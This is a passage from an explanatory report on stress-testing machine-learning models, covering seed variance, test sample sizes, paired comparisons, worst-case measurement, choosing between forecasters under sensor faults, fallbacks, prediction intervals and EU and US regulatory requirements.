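They also trained five copies of BERT, a language model, and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 models had a held-out accuracy between 83.4% and 84.4%, but their accuracy on most of the stress tests varied much more. The rank correlation between held-out and stress-test accuracy ranged from −0.07 to 0.43 across tests. Choosing the model with the best held-out accuracy would therefore often have been little better than choosing at random for finding one that did well on a stress test.

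Recent studies show that the effect of the seed depends on what the evaluator measures. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compares six training runs of a speech recognition model. Their word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings similar to the training data, but by up to 8.57 points on a different collection, Common Voice. The run with the lowest error on the held-out recordings had the highest error on Common Voice, although with six runs this would happen by chance one time in six.

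*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measures how often one can prove that small changes to an input won't change a network's answer. Across ten seeds, this rate had a standard deviation of 28.8%, and the best and worst seeds were 83% apart.

Seeds mattered much less in *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026), which tests whether language models prefer grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap between the best and worst of three seeds averaged 0.06 over 3,264 combinations of grammar rule and training condition. However, this gap tends to grow with the number of seeds, so gaps from three, six and ten seeds aren't directly comparable.

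Repeated training is also a control for claims about training methods. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the researchers had been comparing methods on the assumption that each would give the same score if repeated. When they repeated one method with new seeds, the variation between runs was about twice as large as the error bar usually quoted, which doesn't include differences between training runs.

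The pattern across seeds can also help find the cause of a failure. If every run fails in the same way, the fault probably lies in the data or the design. If only some runs fail, the same data and design can produce a better model, and the developer needs a stress test to identify that model.

### How many cases and training runs are enough

The number of test cases needed depends on the claim. A utility that has bought one trained model needs enough to measure that model's failure rate. In the earlier demand example, the forecaster that repeats yesterday had a mean squared error of 2, and the utility's limit was 2.2. If the errors are normally distributed, measuring the mean squared error to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 3,070 independent hourly errors, or about 130 separate test days.

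A developer who retrains the model every month also needs to test several training runs, because testing one run, even on thousands of days, doesn't reveal how much the next run will differ. If ten runs all pass, up to 26% of future runs could still fail. The LSTM in the flip-flop test had no errors in 100 runs, which lowers this limit to about 3%.

A few runs are not enough to show that two methods are equally good. *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026) compares versions of an image recognition system over three seeds. Two versions had average accuracies of 85.17% and 85.13%, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −1.8 to +1.7 points. Such an interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations of the differences on either side of the average difference with three seeds, but only 0.7 with ten.

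If failure rates vary as widely between training runs as they did for the flip-flop transformers, the evaluator should publish the rate for every run. If nine runs have no failures and one fails 10% of the time, the average is 1%, but no run had that rate. The rates also varied within a single training run, so the evaluator should test the exact saved version that people will use.

### Comparing models on the same cases

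Suppose model A gets 80% of 1,000 questions right, and model B gets 82%. If they answered different questions, the difference has a standard error of about 1.75 points, so the gap of 2 points could easily be luck. If they answered the same questions, a paired test can use the answers on which they disagree. Suppose only B was right on 40 questions, and only A on 20. McNemar's test calculates

(40 − 20) / √(40 + 20) = 2.6,

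a value that would occur by chance only about 1% of the time if the models were equally accurate.

An evaluator can use the same test to compare one model before and after a perturbation. The test measures only the change in accuracy, so if 30 answers change from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right, the result is zero. The evaluator therefore also has to count the changed answers and compare that number with the number in the control runs.

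Pairing is just as useful for numerical forecasts, because a series that is hard for one forecaster is often hard for another. If two forecasters' errors vary equally and have a correlation of 0.9 across series, comparing them on the same series is as precise as testing each on a separate set ten times as large.

### Absolute and relative losses

Dividing the error under a fault by the original error can make an accurate model look fragile, as it did in the ranking from *TS-Fault*. Publishing both errors lets readers calculate the absolute increase in error as well as the relative one.

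Absolute changes can mislead too. GPT-4.1 had an instability of only 1.0 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark, but its original accuracy was only 3.8%. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model can look robust when its score is too low to fall much.

The ordinary average of error ratios can also overstate harm. If a fault multiplies the error by 10 on one series and by 0.1 on another, that average is about 5, which suggests serious harm. The geometric mean is 1, because multiplying by 10 and dividing by 10 cancel out.

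### The average case and the worst one found

The average over many perturbations is the right measure for ordinary use if the perturbations are about as common in the test as in practice. The worst case matters more if someone may attack the model or if a single failure would do serious harm. The two can differ widely. Mistral Large 3 lost 3.6 points on average but 47.3 on the worst tenth of the questions.

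The worst of many measured results is usually partly bad luck. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 perturbations that have no effect, and measures each change in accuracy with a standard error of 1 point. The worst result will be a loss of about 1.9 points on average, or about 2.5 with 100 perturbations. If the evaluator tests each of the 20 separately at the usual 5% level, and the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant.

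The remedy is to find the worst cases with one set of runs and measure them with another. Zhang and colleagues did this to check their noise correction. For GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, they measured a loss of 20.6 points in the worst tenth when they used the same runs for both steps, and 12.0 points when they used separate runs.

A search for worst cases can also miss the most harmful ones, as the attack on the forecaster TimeMoE described earlier did. New runs correct for noise, which makes the worst result look too bad, but not for an incomplete search, which makes it look too mild. Gupta and colleagues concluded that published success rates of attacks on language models were exaggerated, partly because simple defences could easily stop the attacks. None of this casts doubt on a failure that the evaluator can reproduce, such as a wrong integral, however many formulas the evaluator tried before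 finding it.

Developers face the opposite bias when they train several models and keep the one that does best on a stress test. Its score is probably partly good luck. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* compared the results of models trained from different random seeds on two sets of test data. The correlation between the two sets of results was 96.3% in one case but only 45.5% in another. A developer should therefore check the chosen model on new test cases before publishing its failure rate.

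## Deciding when to rely on a model

A stress test measures how large a model's errors are under a particular condition. Whether to use the model also depends on how often that condition occurs, how serious the consequences of the errors are and what the user would do without the model.

### From test results to a decision

1. List the conditions the model will meet in use, such as ordinary days, storms, holidays and frozen sensors. Maintenance logs and the people who run the system are good sources for this.
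2. Estimate how often each condition occurs.
3. Convert the model's error in each condition into the cost of the decisions that depend on the forecast.
4. Do the same for the best available alternative, which may be a simpler forecaster or the method already in use.
5. Approve the model, restrict it to certain conditions, add a fallback or reject it.
6. Retest after any change to the model or its data.

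Steps 2 and 3 give an expected cost for each option:

expected cost = sum over conditions of (share of cases) × (average cost in that condition).

The harm an error causes is often not proportional to its size. Suppose a grid operator keeps 500 megawatts in reserve. A forecast that is 400 megawatts too low every day never exhausts the reserve. Another forecast is 200 megawatts too low on two days out of three and 800 too low on the third. It has the same average error but exhausts the reserve every third day.

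If even one failure would be intolerable, the operator also needs a limit on how often the model may fail, whatever its expected cost. The operator can approve a model that meets this limit and has a lower expected cost than the alternative. If a model does badly only under conditions the operator knows about in advance, such as public holidays, restricting its use may be enough. A fallback works only if the operator notices the condition by the time the forecast is due.

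### Choosing between N-BEATS and the LSTM

Two of the forecasters that Zhao and colleagues tested in *TS-Fault* show how this works. N-BEATS had a mean squared error of 0.449 on clean data and 21.59 under faults. The LSTM had 0.733 and 0.780. If a share q of all contexts contains a fault, their average errors are

N-BEATS: 0.449 + 21.141 × q

LSTM: 0.733 + 0.047 × q.

N-BEATS and the LSTM have equal error when about 1.3% of contexts contain faults. With faults in 0.5% of contexts, N-BEATS has the lower error (0.55 compared with 0.73). With faults in 5%, its error is 1.51 and the LSTM's is 0.74.

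A user only needs to know whether the fault rate is above or below 1.3%. By the 3/n rule from the previous section, about 230 independent contexts without a fault are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1.3%. But a frozen sensor spoils every forecast until someone repairs it, so 230 consecutive hourly forecasts amount to far fewer than 230 independent contexts.

The user should also check whether a third model is better than both. The GRU's average error was lower than the LSTM's both with faults (0.775) and without them (0.680), so these averages give no reason to choose the LSTM. The GRU also performs better than N-BEATS once faults affect more than about 1.1% of contexts.

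### If the faults in use are different

The 1.3% figure assumes that faults in use have the same mix of types and severities as in the benchmark, where every type and severity is equally common. The figure changes a lot if most faults are mild.

| Severity of all faults | N-BEATS error | LSTM error | LSTM is better above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (mildest) | 2.46 | 0.77 | 14% |
| 2 | 9.13 | 0.77 | 3.3% |
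| 3 | 16.4 | 0.79 | 1.8% |
| 4 | 30.4 | 0.78 | 0.9% |
| 5 | 49.6 | 0.79 | 0.6% |

The type of fault matters even more. Shocks and broken links barely raised N-BEATS's median error, while the LSTM's error on clean data is 63% higher than N-BEATS's. If shocks and broken links were the only faults, N-BEATS would probably be the better choice even if every context had one. Its errors under regime changes and cascades must have averaged about 43 to bring its overall figure to 21.59. If only a tenth of faults are regime changes or cascades, the break-even point rises to roughly 7%.

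The break-even point also depends on the data. The published error ratios imply that on the electricity load data, N-BEATS had a clean error of about 1.4 and the LSTM about 0.6, so the LSTM is better there even if faults never occur. On each of the other five datasets, the break-even point is between about 2% and 7%. The average of 1.3% therefore doesn't describe any of the six datasets, and users would do better to repeat the calculation with data like their own.

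The faults in this benchmark were also unusually large, and the researchers placed most of them at moments when they were likely to do harm. Both choices probably make the break-even point too low for ordinary faults. The benchmark also treats every regime change as false, so these numbers don't show which forecaster is better if the regime changes in use are real.

### If errors have different costs

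The break-even point also depends on how error is measured. Faults raised the mean absolute error of N-BEATS from 0.458 to 1.670 and that of the LSTM from 0.638 to 0.661. By this measure, the LSTM is better only if faults affect more than 15% of contexts, a threshold about eleven times as high as the one for squared error. The 15% threshold is the right one for a user for whom an error twice as large is twice as bad.

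Underprediction and overprediction can also have different costs. A utility that predicts too little demand may have to buy expensive power at short notice, while one that predicts too much only pays for a power station it didn't need. Suppose each unit of underprediction costs 5 and each unit of overprediction costs 1. The published errors don't show whether forecasts were too high or too low, so suppose also that each forecaster's errors are split evenly between the two, except for N-BEATS's errors under faults.

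If faults always make N-BEATS predict too little, its average cost rises from 1.37 on clean data to 8.35 under faults, while the LSTM's rises from 1.91 to 1.98. The LSTM then has the lower average cost when faults affect more than about 8% of contexts. If faults always make N-BEATS predict too much, its average cost under faults is only 1.67, so it stays below the LSTM's however common faults are. An evaluator should therefore report the direction of errors as well as their size.

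Unequal costs also change which forecast the utility should use. Raising the forecast by one unit costs 1 more if demand turns out lower and saves 5 if demand turns out higher. The expected cost and saving are equal at the level that demand has a 5/6 chance of staying below. The utility should plan for that level rather than for average demand, but it can find that level only if the model's predicted probabilities are accurate.

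### Detecting a fault and switching models

A user can try to combine the strengths of both forecasters by running N-BEATS by default and switching to the LSTM when a detector finds a fault. Suppose faults affect 5% of contexts, and the detector raises a false alarm on 5% of clean ones.

| Method | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| N-BEATS alone | 1.51 |
| LSTM alone | 0.74 |
| Switching, with 90% of faults detected | 0.58 |
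| Switching, with 50% of faults detected | 1.00 |

The detector has to catch about 75% of faults before switching beats the LSTM alone. This assumes that missed faults are as harmful as detected ones. Large faults are usually easier to detect, so a lower rate might be enough in practice.

How easy a fault is to detect depends on what it looks like. A frozen sensor repeats the same reading, so a simple rule can catch it. A slowly drifting meter looks like a real trend, and telling the two apart may require a second meter. General measures of how much the data have changed can miss the problem, as they did for weekend traffic in the study by Bishi and colleagues.

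A calendar, however, identifies weekends without error. By switching from Chronos-2 to a historical average at weekends, Bishi and colleagues reduced the mean absolute error over the whole test period from 21.70 to 20.46 vehicles per 15 minutes. This was still less accurate than Graph WaveNet, a neural network trained on data from the same road sensors, which had an error of 18.50 without any switching.

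The fallback needs its own stress test, because a simpler forecaster isn't always safer. Repeating the last reading is one of the simplest forecasting methods, but in *TS-Fault* its error under faults was six times that of N-BEATS. A historical average that leaves out the latest readings isn't affected by a sensor that has just failed, but it also can't follow a real change in demand.

### Prediction intervals

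A range around the forecast can warn the user that the forecast is uncertain. One way to construct it, called conformal prediction, works with any forecaster:

1. Run the forecaster on 99 cases that it wasn't trained on.
2. Sort the 99 absolute errors by size and take the 90th smallest.
3. Add that error to each new forecast, and subtract it, to get the two ends of the range.

If the new case comes from the same conditions as the other 99, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, and the range has the same chance of containing the target. This guarantee holds even for a bad forecaster, though its ranges will be wider.

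The guarantee no longer holds when conditions change. Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so a 90% range extends about 1.64 on either side of the forecast. If the standard deviation doubles, the range contains the target only 59% of the time. If the standard deviation stays at 1 but the forecasts become 2 units too low, the range contains the target 36% of the time.

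Even without a change, the guarantee applies only to the average over all cases. If storms make up 2% of hours, ranges that contain the target in 92% of ordinary hours and in no storm hours still reach 90% overall. Users who care about storms have to check storm hours separately.

Some methods widen the predicted range after each miss and narrow it after each success. This can restore the correct average coverage over a long period, but it gives no protection at the moment of a sudden change, because the range widens only after a miss.

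### Human review

A person can check the forecasts that a detector flags, but most of the alarms may be false. Suppose 10 of 1,000 forecasts have faulty inputs, and the detector catches 9 of them but also flags 5% of the rest. The reviewer receives about 59 alarms, of which 9 are real. After dismissing several false alarms, the reviewer may well dismiss a real one.

Human review works best when the reviewer has information that the model lacks. An engineer who can phone the substation can find out whether a jump in demand is real. Someone who has only the model's readings faces the same ambiguity, and an hourly forecast leaves little time to investigate.

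### Training on the tested perturbations

When a model fails a stress test, developers often add similar cases to its training data. Bishi and colleagues measured how well this works for weekend traffic by training Graph WaveNet on different parts of the same dataset. The last three training sets in this table were the same size.

| Training data | Weekend error |
|---|---|
| All weekdays | 24.67 |
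| A sample of weekdays | 29.27 |
| Weekends only | 15.60 |
| A sample of weekdays and weekends | 15.35 |

Replacing some of the weekdays in the training data with weekends nearly halved the error. Training on the full set of weekdays, which had many more examples, reduced it much less. The improvement is real, because the test weekends were not in the training data. But weekends are very similar to one another, so the experiment doesn't show whether training on them would help with a holiday or a road closure.

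Earlier experiments suggest that how far a model can be relied on in new conditions depends on how similar they are to its training conditions. Weather models trained without strong cyclones in one ocean still learned something useful from cyclones elsewhere, but they learned little about cyclones from winter storms. Training on unusual flip-flop strings reduced errors on such strings more than any other remedy, but most models trained this way still made some.

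An intervention can also improve the score without fixing the weakness. Bishi and colleagues added a component to Chronos-2 that adjusts the model to each new context, and prepared it on weekday data. It reduced the error of the model's predicted ranges by 13.1% on weekdays but raised it by 8.3% at weekends. They also changed Graph WaveNet to rescale each context by its own mean and spread. The gap between its weekday and weekend errors narrowed from 43% to 26%, but only because the model got worse on weekdays. Its weekend error was also higher, at 27.85 compared with 24.67 for the version trained on all weekdays without this change.

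Training on perturbations also teaches a model how common they are. Suppose 90% of the jumps in the earlier demand example are meter faults in training, but 90% are real in use. The forecast that minimizes squared error on the training data rises by only 2 after a jump. Its mean squared error in use is 293, compared with 37 for the best forecast there. A developer who trains on thousands of simulated meter faults but few real changes in demand could create this problem while raising the model's score on a fault test.

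To find out what the training has achieved, the evaluator can test the model on:

- new examples of the faults used in training
- more severe versions of them
- a type of fault left out of training
- recorded incidents, with both real changes and faults
- clean data

If only the scores on the first set improve, the model has learned the test. The secret combinations of faults mentioned earlier can serve the same purpose. There are many to choose from, because even the order matters. A spike added to a sensor that is already drifting gives different readings from a drift that starts after a spike. Zhao and colleagues tested only single faults and left systematic tests of combinations to future work.

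### Retesting

Any new training run calls for a retest, even if only the random seed has changed. A new version of a pretrained forecaster, a replacement sensor or a different way of filling gaps in the data also calls for one. The evaluator should repeat the tests that the original approval depended on and add new cases.

The right choice between the same models can change over time. If ageing sensors raise the fault rate from 1% to 2%, the LSTM overtakes N-BEATS in the example above. The comparison can be recalculated from the existing test results, as long as someone keeps counting the faults.

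### Whether stress tests predict performance in use

There is little direct evidence on whether stress tests predict how a model will perform in use. None of the forecasting studies discussed so far compared a model's stress-test results with its later performance in use. Zhao and colleagues leave large-scale field validation of their benchmark to future work. Their claim that choosing a forecaster by its error on clean data favours the one most likely to fail in use is therefore a prediction rather than an observation.

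The closest evidence is indirect. In the self-driving car study, cases that were unsafe in simulation were much more often unsafe on a test track, but the comparison was small and didn't include public roads. In another study, forecasting models chosen because they responded correctly when a trend or similar feature was strengthened did better on real series with that feature.

In the traffic study, Bishi and colleagues used earlier data to choose a forecaster for weekdays and one for weekends. The combination beat both pretrained forecasters on later data, so separate weekday and weekend results were a better guide than a single average would have been. This is only a small piece of evidence, since the study used past records of a condition that recurs every week and did not test an artificial fault or a model in actual use.

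Expert judgment isn't a reliable substitute for testing. Bishi and colleagues wrote down five predictions about their results in advance. One held in part, two were wrong, and they couldn't or didn't test the other two. One of the wrong predictions was that their method of adapting Chronos-2 would reduce the weekend loss.

A single utility would need a long time to collect better evidence. If faults affect 1% of days, it sees about four faulty days a year, which is too few to compare two models. Several utilities could pool their records. Each would have to save the model's inputs, its forecasts and the eventual outcomes, and publish its stress-test results before the faults occurred. They could also run the rejected models without acting on their forecasts. Otherwise the records would cover only models that had passed the test, and nobody could check whether the models that failed would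 have done worse.

### What the rules require

The robustness requirements in Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act apply only to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. These include AI used as a safety component in the supply of electricity, but an ordinary demand forecaster would not automatically be covered. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, which may involve backup or fail-safe plans. Their instructions must state how accurate they are and by which measures. *Recital 75*, an explanatory passage of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives the example of a system that safely interrupts its operation when it detects certain anomalies or leaves predetermined boundaries, which resembles the switch to a fallback described above.

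The article sets no maximum error and lists no perturbations to test. It also doesn't specify whether developers must report accuracy separately for each condition, so a single average might satisfy its wording. The Commission is supposed to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways to measure robustness.

These obligations don't apply yet. A July 2026 amendment, published in the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, sets the starting date at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and at 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products already subject to EU safety law. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish standards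 on how to comply, which were still unpublished in July 2026.

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other American bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on models. Their *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends much of the procedure in this section. Under the guidance, banks should test a model more rigorously if it is complex or important to their business. They may test it on data from outside the training sample or from a later period, and compare it with other methods. They should normally validate a model before its first use, then compare its output with real outcomes and monitor it as conditions change. If they urgently need a model before validation is complete, they should consider limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. They should also validate models bought from suppliers, even if the supplier keeps the code and training data secret, as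 developers of pretrained forecasters often do.

The guidance doesn't prescribe particular stress tests or pass marks, and it isn't enforceable. The Federal Reserve states that regulators won't criticise a bank merely for not following it, though they may still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

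The guidance also excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own), but defines neither term. It clearly covers a statistical forecast of loan losses and excludes a chatbot, but a pretrained forecaster such as Chronos is harder to classify because it generates forecasts token by token, like a language model. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the other two agencies, announces that the regulators will ask for information about how banks use AI, including the types the guidance excludes.
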